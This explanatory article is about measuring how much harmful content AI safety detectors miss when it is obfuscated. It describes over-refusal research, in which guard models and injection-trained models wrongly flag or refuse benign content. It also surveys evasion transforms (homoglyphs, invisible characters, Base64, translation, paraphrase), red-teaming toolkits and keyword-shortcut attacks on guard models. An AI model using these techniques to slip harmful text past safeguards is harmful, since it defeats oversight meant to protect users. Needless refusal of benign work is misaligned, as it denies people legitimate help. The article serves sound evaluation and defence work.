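# How to measure what a harmful-content detector misses when the content is obfuscated

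## What is a harmful-content detector, and what is its blind spot?

A harmful-content detector is a program that classifies a piece of text as harmful or harmless. What counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy, but most policies cover hate speech, threats and instructions for building weapons. Online platforms run these detectors on users' posts, and chatbot companies run them on conversations between users and language models.

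Every detector has a blind spot, which is the harmful content it fails to flag, whether or not anyone has measured how much there is. Obfuscation accounts for part of it. A detector may flag a harmful text in plain writing (the canonical form) but miss the same text once someone has misspelled, encoded, translated or reworded it (an obfuscated form). A transform is the rule or procedure that turns the canonical form into the obfuscated one. It changes how the content looks but leaves its meaning recoverable.

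### Where a detector sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the protective layers that developers put around language models, sorts detectors by when they act. A detector in front of the model reads the user's prompt and can block it before it reaches the model. A detector behind the model reads the output before the user sees it, and if it blocks the output, the system sends a stock refusal instead. A smaller group monitors the model's internal computations while it processes the text, which usually requires access to those internals.

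Whether a detector checks prompts or outputs matters for measurement because one can be harmful when the other isn't. A harmful prompt may draw a refusal, and a prompt that looks innocent may draw a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues define a "pass guardrail rate" as the share of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) that a detector classes as safe. This rate measures missed malicious requests for a prompt detector and missed harmful answers for an output detector. A rate of 20% could describe either failure, so it is close to useless without the detector's position.

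Many guard models receive both the prompt and the response but are instructed to judge only the response (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025, *Guarding the Meaning*).

### Rules, guard models and judges

The simplest detector is a rule. A keyword list flags any text that contains a listed word. A regular expression, or regex, flags any text that fits a pattern, such as three digits followed by a dash and four more digits. Both are still in commercial use. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes word filters that block exact matches to listed words in prompts and model responses. Microsoft lets Azure customers build a blocklist from terms or regexes and apply it to the input and output filters. Rules take almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why a rule flagged a text.

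Developers train a guard model on labelled examples to mark prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are well-known families. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. One early method, Self Defense, passes a model's answer back to a language model and prompts it to check for harm. Wang and colleagues put Llama Guard and Self Defense in one class because both use large language models. Separating them is more useful for studying obfuscation, because a guard model's training examples are an obvious place to look for the cause of its misses.

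Real products combine these kinds of detector. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists both exact-match word filters and a machine-learning filter for personal information in one product. A harmful text gets through such a product only if every detector misses it, so the product can catch a text that only one detector flags.

### One changed character

Suppose a company's filter blocks every outgoing message that contains "bluebird", the name of an unannounced product. The filter looks for that exact sequence of characters. If someone types "b1uebird", with the digit one in place of the "l", the filter finds no match and the message goes out. The colleague who receives it can still read the name easily.

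An administrator can replace the keyword with a regex that accepts either "l" or "1" as the second character. That catches the new spelling but still misses "blue-bird". Allowing a space or hyphen in the middle catches "blue-bird", but it also blocks a birdwatcher's note about a blue bird. No pattern built from these letters will catch a paraphrase such as "the azure one".

A trained model can also depend on particular wording, even though nobody gave it a word list. Training rewards whatever separates the labels in the training data, so if a certain wording appears almost only in texts with one label, a classifier can score well by relying on that wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in two widely used training sets for guard models. Guard models trained on those sets often changed their classification when the wording appeared.

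Evidence that detectors learn shortcuts is older than guard models. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested four hate-speech detectors on short, hand-written texts resembling user posts. Some texts negated a hateful statement, such as "No [group] deserves to die". Two classifiers built on BERT, a language model of the time, correctly classified 12.8% and 12.0% of these harmless texts. Perspective, a commercial system from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly classified 3.8%. The fourth detector did well on them, mainly because it flagged very little of anything. All four did badly on slurs that members of the targeted group use in a friendly way. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models had to some extent encoded "overly simplistic keyword-based decision rules". They inferred this from the pattern of errors because they couldn't inspect the models' internals, but the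 inference is hard to avoid.

Later detectors have related problems. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probing classifiers, small classifiers that work on a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. It reports that they wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Pinneri and Louizos report that a guard model gave the output "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The word "unsafe" probably lowered the second score. The two refusals arguably differ slightly in meaning, but neither contains any harm.

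*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) showed guard models each prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and found that the unsafe score often jumped abruptly when one telling fragment was added. These jumps are weaker evidence than a false alarm, since a single word can change what a sentence means, and the comparison favours a guard model introduced in the same paper.

General-purpose models can also miss harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models acting as moderators, gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slurs or profanity. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B did not. This single example cannot establish why OLMo-2-7B missed it.

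A surface-pattern detector is any detector whose verdict depends mainly on wording, characters or format. Keyword lists are surface-pattern detectors by construction, but only testing can show whether a given guard model or judge is one. An obfuscation-robust detector gives nearly the same verdict when the form of the content changes and the meaning does not. The term applies only to the transforms included in the test.

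### Error rates and the threshold

Most trained detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the text. Take an invented test with 50 harmful and 200 harmless texts, and a detector whose score runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| Threshold | Harmful texts flagged | Recall | False-negative rate | Harmless texts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
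| 0.5 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 10% | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 30% | 2 of 200 | 1% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Between the two rows, the operator changed one numerical setting and left the detector itself the same. Misses tripled, and false alarms fell by four fifths.

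A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Röttger and colleagues counted a text as flagged if Perspective scored it at 50% or higher. At that cutoff, Perspective flagged 89.5% of the hateful texts in HateCheck, but also 51.8% of the non-hateful ones. SiftNinja, a commercial detector from the company Two Hat, flagged 9.0% of the hateful texts and 13.4% of the non-hateful ones. Neither false-positive rate would carry over to ordinary traffic, because the harmless texts in HateCheck are deliberately hard to classify, but the two products make different trade-offs between missed hate and false alarms. A low false-positive rate doesn't show that a detector works either, since one that never flags anything has a rate of zero. In *Safety-Flag*, the OLMo model that did not flag the statement about disabled children is the one with few false alarms.

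A fair comparison therefore measures detectors' recall at the same false-positive rate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) did this with a small classifier and a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. At a strict false-positive rate, the small classifier kept far more of its recall. The reasoning model's confidence scores had clustered at the extremes, so moving the threshold gives an operator little control over the balance between misses and false alarms. Exact-match rules and judges that answer only yes or no produce no score, so they have no threshold to adjust.

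### Two comparisons that look alike

Put two invented detectors through a test of 50 harmful texts, once in canonical form and once after a transform, with each detector's threshold held still:

| Detector | Canonical form flagged | Obfuscated form flagged | Detector gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 points |
| B | 24 of 50 (48%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 0 points |

Each row compares one detector's recall on the canonical items with its recall on the obfuscated forms of those items. The detector gap is the first recall minus the second, and it measures how much recall the detector loses to the transform. The obfuscated column compares two detectors on the same items, so an operator can see which one catches more text in that form.

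The answers can differ. B catches more obfuscated text than A, and its gap is zero, so B is obfuscation-robust relative to this transform. But B also misses 26 of the 50 texts in plain English, so choosing it for its gap alone would mean choosing a poor detector. Someone who sees only that A scores 40% on encoded text may make the opposite mistake and blame the encoding, but that score would be the same if A had also scored 40% on the plain text. A study that runs a keyword filter and a guard model only on encoded prompts can rank the two on that set, but it can't measure how much the encoding lowered either one's score.

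### Where the method comes from

The idea of disguising known bad items to test a detector comes from computer security. Virus scanners of the early 2000s relied largely on signatures, which are stretches of program code that identify a known virus. Test laboratories certified scanners by running them on viruses already in circulation, which did not measure whether a scanner could detect a virus after its author had rearranged its code.

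In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) first confirmed that three commercial scanners detected eight viruses. They then generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus with four program transforms: renaming variables, inserting code that does nothing, reordering instructions, and encoding part of the program and adding a decoder. The variants were as malicious as the originals, so a scanner should have flagged all of them. Reordering and encoding caused far more misses than renaming or inserting code. In some cases, changing one letter from upper to lower case was enough for a scanner to miss the virus, although the program ran exactly as before.

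They also worked out which lines of a virus each scanner depended on. Sophos's scanner appeared to use the entire program text as the signature for three viruses, and its false-negative rate for those three was 100%. A long signature causes few false alarms because it rarely matches an innocent program, but almost any edit to the virus stops it from matching. In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues (2005) concluded more generally that pattern matching looks only at syntax, and proposed a detector that takes account of what the instructions do.

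Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004), in *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, applied the idea to systems that watch network traffic for attacks. They tested Snort, an open-source system, and RealSecure, a commercial one, on ten known attacks. Both detected all ten in their original form. Automatically generated variants, or mutants, then evaded Snort for six of the ten attacks and RealSecure for nine. The testers stopped working on an attack as soon as one mutant evaded detection, so these figures count attacks with at least one successful mutant and are not false-negative rates. Finding one successful mutant is much easier than finding a high average miss rate.

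Vigna and colleagues checked on the target machine whether each mutant attack had succeeded and discarded those that had not, because a system that ignores a broken attack has made no mistake. The same safeguard applies to text, where the equivalent of a broken attack is an item so garbled that nobody can recover its meaning.

Both teams warned against ranking the products from these results, because they had sampled only a few of an enormous number of disguises and a different sample might have reversed the order. Vigna and colleagues also noted that a manual evaluation had rated similar versions of the two systems quite resistant to evasion. Their own automated search, which used many of the same techniques, found otherwise. They called the holes in a signature "blind spots", and Kruegel, Balzarotti and colleagues acknowledged in a later paper that such tests had found them by random, unguided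 generation.

HateCheck brought systematic testing of this sort to hate-speech classifiers. Researchers had usually scored these classifiers on held-back examples from the same dataset as the training data. A shortcut that works on the training data also works on those examples, so a classifier can score well by relying on it. Röttger and colleagues wrote 29 tests, each for one specific ability, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate. The final set has 3,728 short texts, and at least four of five annotators confirmed the label of each.

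Five of the tests concern spelling, such as swapped letters, missing spaces between words, and digits in place of letters. Eleven others contain harmless texts made by minimally editing hateful ones, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". These edits reverse the meaning while barely changing the text, so the detector's verdict should change. Under obfuscation the verdict should stay the same, because only the form of the text changes. A detector that relies on surface patterns is prone to get both kinds of case wrong.

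*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages and adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, since tricks with Latin letters do not transfer unchanged to other scripts. In the original *HateCheck*, Röttger and colleagues caution that passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness, and that claiming more than that misuses the test.

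## Which transforms do red teams use, and why does each one defeat some detectors?

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Red teams that test language models draw on a large stock of transforms, many of them much older than language models. Here is what the main families do to one harmless phrase, in rough order of distance from plain text:

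| Family | "feed the cat" becomes | Who can still read it | Can a program restore the original exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | fede teh cat | Anyone | No, it has to guess the intended words |
| Split words | f-e-e-d t-h-e c-a-t | Anyone | Yes, if it knows the separator |
| Look-alike letters | feed the cаt (with a Cyrillic "а") | Anyone, and it looks unchanged | Usually, with a table of look-alikes |
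| Invisible characters | feed the cat (with a hidden character inside "cat") | Anyone, and it looks unchanged | Usually, by deleting them |
| Letter-for-symbol writing | f33d 7h3 c47 | Most people, slowly | Not always, since a 7 may really be a 7 |
| Simple cipher (ROT13) | srrq gur png | Patient people and many language models | Yes |
| Encoding (Base64) | ZmVlZCB0aGUgY2F0 | Software and many language models | Yes |
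| Translation | nourris le chat | French speakers and multilingual models | No |
| Mixed languages | feed le chat | People and models that know both | No |
| Euphemism or paraphrase | give the tabby its dinner | Any English speaker | No |
| Image | a photo of the phrase on a sticky note | Anyone who can see it, and models that accept images | No, it has to recognise the letters |

### Changes to the spelling

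The changes near the top of the table defeat a keyword list by breaking the exact match, as "b1uebird" did. People hardly notice these changes because they read words in context and correct small errors automatically.

Look-alike letters are harder for a human moderator to spot. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, gives the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" different numbers, so a computer treats "cat" and "cаt" as different words, although they look identical in most fonts. Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, have the same effect when inserted into a word. A moderator who checks the filter's log will see what looks like a listed word, with no sign of why the filter let it through.

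One component of garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses, uses invisible characters, look-alikes and deletion characters. It also uses control characters that make text appear on screen in a different order from the stored one. Another component hides a whole message in invisible characters attached to an emoji. A person sees only the emoji, but the language model also receives the hidden characters and may be able to decode them.

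Leetspeak replaces letters with symbols, and any reader can see the change. A keyword list can include the most common spellings, but the number of possible spellings grows quickly. If five letters of a word each have one possible substitute, the word has 32 spellings, and leetspeak usually has more than one substitute per letter.

### How a model cuts up text

A stray hyphen can change what a guard model receives, even though the model doesn't compare strings. Before a typical language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the model their numbers. Developers build the vocabulary from frequent sequences of characters, so a common word usually has its own token, while a rare string is split into several. A tokeniser might keep "feed" whole and cut "f33d" into "f", "33" and "d".

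A guard model that has learned to associate one token with harm must learn separately that a sequence of smaller tokens spells the same word. It may well have learned this for common misspellings, since the web is full of them. If tokenisation causes the misses, familiar obfuscations should therefore cause fewer of them than unusual ones.

It is hard to tell from misses alone why a transform defeats a detector. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes token splitting, which puts extra punctuation or spaces inside words, as a way past "token-based filters". *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Ant Group on guard models, lists "tokenization disruption", which covers both spaced-out letters and words run together. Both names imply that these transforms work by changing how text is split into tokens. A guard model that misses hyphenated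 text may have trouble with the fragments, but such text is also rare among the labelled examples that guard models learn from, and either problem would produce the same miss.

### Encodings, ciphers and mismatched generalisation

ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The alphabet has 26 letters, so applying it twice restores the text. It preserves each word's length and pattern of repeated letters, so the double "e" in "feed" becomes a double "r" in "srrq".

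Base64, a standard way of carrying data through systems that accept only text, leaves much less of the original text intact. It writes every three bytes as four characters, so the 12 characters of "feed the cat" become 16 and the spaces disappear. The same word is encoded differently depending on where it starts within a group of three bytes, so adding one encoded spelling of each banned word to a keyword list isn't enough.

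Keyword lists and regexes written for plain text miss encoded text almost by definition. For trained models, the usual explanation is mismatched generalisation, a term from *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails. A chat model learns to read from a huge body of text that includes Base64, program code and dozens of languages, but it learns what to refuse from far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. It may therefore be able to read forms of text that its refusals don't cover.

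*Jailbroken* proposed mismatched generalisation to explain failures in a chat model's own refusals. The explanation extends fairly naturally to guard models, since developers usually make one by training an existing language model further on labelled examples. But a small guard model may be unable to read Base64, in which case a gap in its safety training would not explain the miss. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called mismatched generalisation part of a "prominent hypothesis" and said the specific reasons for such failures were not well enough understood.

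Giarrusso and colleagues accept the hypothesis and suggest that models may become more vulnerable as a request moves further from anything in their safety training, but their data give this little support. They had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, an Italian chat model, and labelled the techniques in the resulting 1,364 conversations. Encoding and obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), the lowest rate of the seven families of technique. Students who used no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 (6.4%), and with counts this small the difference could easily be chance.

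These success rates are against a chat model with no separate detector, and most conversations combined several techniques. But the low figure makes sense if a 7-billion-parameter model often couldn't follow an encoded request. An attacker who wants an answer has to change the text enough that the detector misses it, but not so much that the model can't read it.

### Translation, euphemism and paraphrase

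Translation replaces the words but leaves the meaning roughly intact, so an English keyword list will catch only names and borrowed words. A guard model may do better, depending on how much labelled data its developers had in that language. Red teams therefore favour low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. They also mix languages within a sentence, putting the telling word in one language and the surrounding grammar in another.

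Some transforms change the script but keep the language. *SingGuard-NSFA* includes pinyin, Chinese written in Latin letters, as in "ni hao ma". Without tone marks, one pinyin syllable can stand for many characters, so a reader or model has to infer the word from context.

A transformed prompt can also change the form of the answer. Microsoft's *Converters*, a documentation page for its open-source red-teaming toolkit PyRIT, gives a harmless example. The toolkit translates "What is the capital of France?" into French, and the chat model answers in French. A detector that checks the model's answers would have to work in French as well, even though the user wrote the question in English.

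Euphemism and paraphrase are the most ordinary-looking transforms. "Give the tabby its dinner" contains no odd characters, its tokens are common, and guard models are trained on millions of sentences like it, so neither altered tokenisation nor a rare form can explain a miss. A keyword list fails as it did on "the azure one", and a guard model can fail if it has learned to rely on particular words.

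### Keyword shortcuts in guard models

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such words in guard models that read prompts. They suspected that the training data was the cause. In the data for a guard model called WildGuard, much of it written by language models, harmless prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. A model could classify many of them correctly by telling questions from commands, such as "How do I feed the cat?" from "Feed the cat", without assessing whether the request is harmful.

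To find the candidate words, they computed the local mutual information between each word *w* and each label *y* (safe or harmful):

LMI(*w*, *y*) = p(*w*, *y*) · log( p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*) )

Here p(*w*, *y*) is how often the word and the label occur together, p(*y* | *w*) is the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label, and p(*y*) is the label's overall share. If half of a training set is harmful, a common word with p(*w*, *y*) = 0.10 that is harmful in 80% of its occurrences scores 0.10 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.047. A rare slur with p(*w*, *y*) = 0.001 that is harmful in all of its occurrences scores about 0.0007. The measure strongly favours common words, which are the ones a model can use most often. In WildGuard's data, the five tokens most associated with "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The harmful list included "controversial" and "target",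 but also "from".

Tasawong and colleagues then tried the words on two guard models, WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. Both models flagged meaningless strings of harmful-associated words more often as the number of words grew. In a second experiment, they appended safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts in plain English. NemoGuard missed as many as 135 of these prompts, and WildGuard as many as 20. Their recall on the same benchmark, ORBench, suggests that without the added words NemoGuard would miss about 40 and WildGuard about 5. The added words therefore roughly tripled or quadrupled the misses, but both models still caught at least four fifths of the prompts.

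The benchmark results also suggest that keywords influence WildGuard's verdict but don't determine it. In the XSTest benchmark, even the harmful prompts are worded like WildGuard's safe training examples. On average, 36.2% of the words in those harmful prompts are associated with safe examples and only 13.5% with harmful ones, yet WildGuard flagged 91.5% of the prompts. It flagged only 85.1% of the harmful prompts in its own test set, where the keyword mix almost exactly matches that of the harmful training examples. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the deliberately adversarial prompts in that set, which is reasonable, but a pure keyword detector would have flagged a larger share there than on XSTest.

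They also tried to subtract the shortcut. For each prompt, they ran WildGuard on a shuffled copy, which keeps the keywords and destroys the sentence, and took part of that score away from the original score. The effect depended on which keywords they targeted:

| WildGuard, average over six benchmarks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| Harmful-associated keywords discounted in full | 86.3% | 75.0% |
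| Safe-associated keywords discounted in full | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. Every gain on one side came with a loss on the other, because the keywords had also been helping the model reach correct verdicts. Discounting them does not help the model understand the rest of the sentence.

A weakness of this design, as Feng and colleagues point out, is that adding words to a prompt may change its meaning or add real evidence about its label. A string of alarming words isn't obviously a harmless prompt, even if nobody can identify a request in it. This objection applies less to the appended question words, since they leave the harmful request intact. All of this concerns prompts, and Tasawong and colleagues say that detectors of model responses need separate study.

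Some models trained to resist prompt injection also rely on surface cues. In prompt injection, hostile instructions sit inside a document or web page that the model has to process. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, report that inserting one token common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models trained this way missed 73–86% of attacks that lacked the learned cues and refused 25–71% of benign content. Refusing a task is not quite the same as labelling text, but the training method is similar enough to make these results worrying for detectors.

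### Text as a picture

Rendering a phrase as an image removes its text characters, so a detector that accepts only text has nothing to classify. Its miss therefore doesn't measure how well it classifies text. The system can catch the phrase only if it also has a detector that handles images or a step that extracts text from them.

ASCII art falls between text and images because it uses punctuation marks to draw the shapes of letters. A text detector receives the characters, but they are tokenized as slashes and brackets rather than the words they draw. Unlike a photographed note, a QR code is unreadable to a person, but a phone can decode it.

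### What a program can undo

If a transform is reversible, a program can sometimes restore the canonical form before the text reaches the detector, which then receives the kind of text it was trained on. ROT13, Base64, hexadecimal and Morse code all have exact inverses, except that Morse discards capitalization. Even a shifted alphabet with an unknown shift has only 25 possibilities to try.

Recognizing that text is encoded is harder than decoding it. The word "feed" is valid hexadecimal and valid Base64, so a program that decodes everything it can would turn it into junk. Red teams also stack transforms. In Microsoft's example, a language model rephrases a request about cutting down a tree, and then a second transform puts dashes between the letters. Stripping the dashes recovers the rephrased sentence, but no program can calculate the original wording from it. PyRIT can also convert only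 a selected part of a prompt, so a decoder has to find where the converted part begins and ends.

Spelling changes can be reversed, but not always reliably. A program can easily delete zero-width characters, but some scripts and emoji need them. A look-alike table can turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", but applying it everywhere damages real Russian text. Reversing leetspeak or typos requires guessing the intended word. Translation and paraphrase have no inverse, because many originals can lead to the same result. For example, a program may translate "nourris le chat" as "give the cat some food", which helps a guard model but not a filter looking for the word "feed".

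One PyRIT converter keeps only the first letter of each word, so "feed the cat" becomes "f t c", which could equally stand for "fix the car". Because the meaning can't be recovered, this converter isn't a transform in the sense used here.

### Two taxonomies

Researchers have published several classifications of these techniques, and their categories don't match. Giarrusso and colleagues sort all jailbreaks into seven families by how they work, including "Encoding & Obfuscation". *SingGuard-NSFA* covers security threats to AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running code. It has nine variants under "Encoding & Structural Obfuscation" and four under "Multilingual Obfuscation".

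| Transform | Giarrusso and colleagues | *SingGuard-NSFA* |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling, stray characters | Surface obfuscation | Noise character injection |
| Split or joined words | Token splitting | Tokenization disruption |
| Base64 | Linguistic encoding | An encoding variant of its own |
| Low-resource language | Linguistic encoding, with a separate entry | Multilingual obfuscation |
| Paraphrase | Semantic rewriting | No entry in either obfuscation group |
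| Restating a request as mathematics | In another family, cognitive overload | An encoding variant |
| Text in images | Embedded prompting | Outside its text-only scope |

The disagreement about paraphrase matters most because it changes what an average for "obfuscation" covers. Under the first scheme, the average would include both rewording and Base64, although a program can undo only Base64. Under the second, it would leave rewording out. Two studies could report very different figures for the same detector and both be correct, so results are only comparable for individual transforms. Both schemes also contain entries that aren't transforms in the sense used here, such as trigger phrases that an attacker adds to a request without disguising it.

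*SingGuard-NSFA* pairs every risky variant with a harmless example, which is a good idea, but some of the examples are better tests than others. The harmless Base64 example is an encoded greeting, so a detector that flags all Base64 would wrongly flag it. The harmless URL-encoding example is an ordinary question about why a space becomes "%20". A detector that flags all URL-encoded text could still pass that question, and the result would overstate its ability to tell harmful encoded text from harmless encoded text.

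A taxonomy of tricks can also be included in a detector's prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations containing successful jailbreaks of all kinds. It recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. The set had no innocent conversations, so the test couldn't measure how many extra false alarms the taxonomy would cause.

### Transforms in standard toolkits

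Applying these transforms no longer requires special skill. In May 2026 the PyRIT documentation listed 82 converters, 63 of which turn text into other text. The 82 cover every family in the table at the top, from swapped characters to QR codes. Some do other jobs, such as writing new malicious questions or wrapping a prompt in a jailbreak template, so fewer than 82 are transforms.

The current garak documentation lists 20 encoding probes, including Base64, ROT13, Morse, Braille and leetspeak. Four of the 20 are off by default. garak's *Buffs* describes separate components that modify the prompts of other probes. One uses the translation service DeepL to translate prompts into low-resource languages, and another paraphrases them with a model small enough to run without a graphics card.

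The stated goal of garak's encoding probes is to "make the model say an encoded payload". Garak calls its check for the decoded text in the model's answer a "detector", which makes the scores easy to misread. A high score means that the target model decoded and repeated the text, whether or not a content filter would have caught it.

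## How is a paired test set built, and how is the gap calculated?

Measuring the detector gap takes a set of pairs, each made up of a harmful item and its obfuscated copy. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect harmful items in plain writing and have people confirm the labels.
2. Apply the transform to every item.
3. Check that a reader can still recover the meaning, and drop both halves of any pair that fails.
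4. Run both forms through the detector at the same threshold, and save the verdict on every item.
5. Repeat the process with harmless items on the same topics.

The first step goes wrong if the tester selects only texts that the detector has already flagged. Canonical recall on that set is 100% by construction, so the set can't show how much the detector misses in plain writing.

In the second step, the tester has to decide how much of each text to change. Swapping letters in one word that signals harmful content is a different test from swapping them throughout the text.

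The third step takes little effort for encodings such as Base64, because a program can decode the copy and compare it with the original. For leetspeak or paraphrase, people have to read the copy. They should see only the obfuscated text, because anyone who has just read the original will find the copy easy to decipher.

The threshold stays the same for plain and disguised messages because an operator usually can't separate them in advance. The tester also needs a rule for missing verdicts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, had to screen for a "helpful mode" in which a guard model produced substantive content instead of a classification. Counting this as a miss makes sense if the product would let the prompt through, but not if it blocks any prompt that gets no verdict.

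### How the obfuscated item gets its label

Software testers often have no answer key for checking a program's output, which they call the oracle problem. Moderation has the same problem, because when a filter passes an encoded message, someone has to work out whether it should have. Pairing each harmful message with an obfuscated copy avoids this. The tester knows the original is harmful and has checked that the copy keeps its meaning, so the copy can be labeled harmful without relying on a second detector.

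Paired testing is a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. For instance, reversing a list of numbers doesn't change their total, so if a program gives different totals for the two orders, the tester knows it is faulty without knowing the right total.

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to software that moderates users' posts. Annotators labelled 1,476 of 2,000 English and Chinese messages as toxic, and 121 of those toxic messages were deliberately disguised. The team derived eleven transforms from the 121 disguised messages, requiring each transform to preserve the meaning, resemble what real users write and have a clear definition. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) extended the approach to toxic text in pictures, with 21 transforms.

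If altering a text changes its meaning, the original's label is wrong for the copy. This is a common fault. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of the test cases from leading text-altering tools had inconsistent meaning or incorrect grammar. To check their own, they had two annotators rate 1,100 altered sentences for toxicity, viewing one sentence at a time in shuffled order. The average rating was 4.51 out of 5, which is good, but an average can hide a few illegible sentences, so it is safer to check every pair.

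### A worked example

Take an invented test of one prompt detector on 200 harmful prompts, with one transform:

| | Caught when obfuscated | Missed when obfuscated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in plain form | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Missed in plain form | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

Recall on the canonical form is 180/200, or 90%. Recall on the obfuscated form is 124/200, or 62%. The detector gap is the difference, 28 percentage points.

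The 120 prompts caught both times and the 16 missed both times contribute equally to both recalls, so the other two cells give the same gap: (60 − 4)/200 = 28%. The four prompts caught only when obfuscated may have scored close to the threshold, or the detector may react to odd formatting, so they aren't necessarily a mistake in the test.

A study can also express the loss as a share of the prompts the detector caught in plain form. The detector caught 180 prompts in plain form and missed 60 of those when they were obfuscated, a loss of one third. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators, and a study that reports only one can mislead readers.

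*MTTM* reports the lost share. For each product, it discarded every text that the product missed in plain form, altered the rest, and counted how many altered copies the product missed. Google's Perspective flagged 168 of 537 sexual messages in plain form, a recall of 31%. It missed 51.6% of those 168 after letters were split into look-alike pairs, such as "VV" for "W". Its recall across all 537 messages could therefore have fallen by at most 16 percentage points. The exact gap is unknown because *MTTM* did not test altered copies of the discarded messages, and Perspective might have caught some of them.

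Pairing also limits how much wrong labels distort the gap. Suppose the 16 prompts missed in both forms were actually harmless. Without them, recall would be 180/184 (98%) in plain form and 124/184 (67%) when obfuscated. Plain-form recall would rise by eight points, but the gap would only grow from 28 points to 30.

### How certain is the gap?

A different sample of 200 prompts would have given a slightly different gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs caught only in plain form, *c* the number caught only when obfuscated, and *n* the number of pairs. The standard error, which measures this sampling variation, is:

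SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

In the example, the standard error is √(64 − 15.68)/200, or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 21 to 35 points.

If the tester had used 200 plain prompts and 200 unrelated obfuscated ones, the standard error would have been about 4.0 points. Matching the paired precision would have taken about 270 prompts of each kind. Pairing saves more prompts when the detector's verdicts on the two forms agree more closely. Even with pairing, narrowing the interval to three points on each side would take about 1,030 pairs.

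This simple interval can be unreliable in small or extreme samples. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, warned that it can produce impossible limits. If a detector caught nine of ten prompts only in plain form and missed the tenth in both forms, the interval's upper limit would be 109 points, although the gap cannot exceed 100. If no verdict changed, the interval would have zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. With 64 changed verdicts, the simple formula is adequate.

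McNemar's test asks whether a gap this large could plausibly arise if the transform made no difference. In that case, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test therefore uses only the changed verdicts:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 4)² / 64 = 3,136 / 64 = 49

If there were no real effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The chance of 64 fair coin tosses splitting 60 to 4 or more unevenly is less than one in a trillion.

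The test and the confidence interval use different standard errors because the test assumes that the true gap is zero, as *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* explains. Under that assumption, the standard error is √64/200, or 4 percentage points. The gap is seven times that, which gives a test statistic of 7² = 49.

The version of the test matters when few verdicts change. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probability directly. The mid-*p* version subtracts half the probability of the observed split before doubling for the two directions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, using a 5% limit on false positives. The exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.0%, so it is too cautious and misses real differences. The mid-*p* test's rate averaged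 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The formula above had a rate over 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never over 5.4%. They recommend the mid-*p* test and advise against the exact one.

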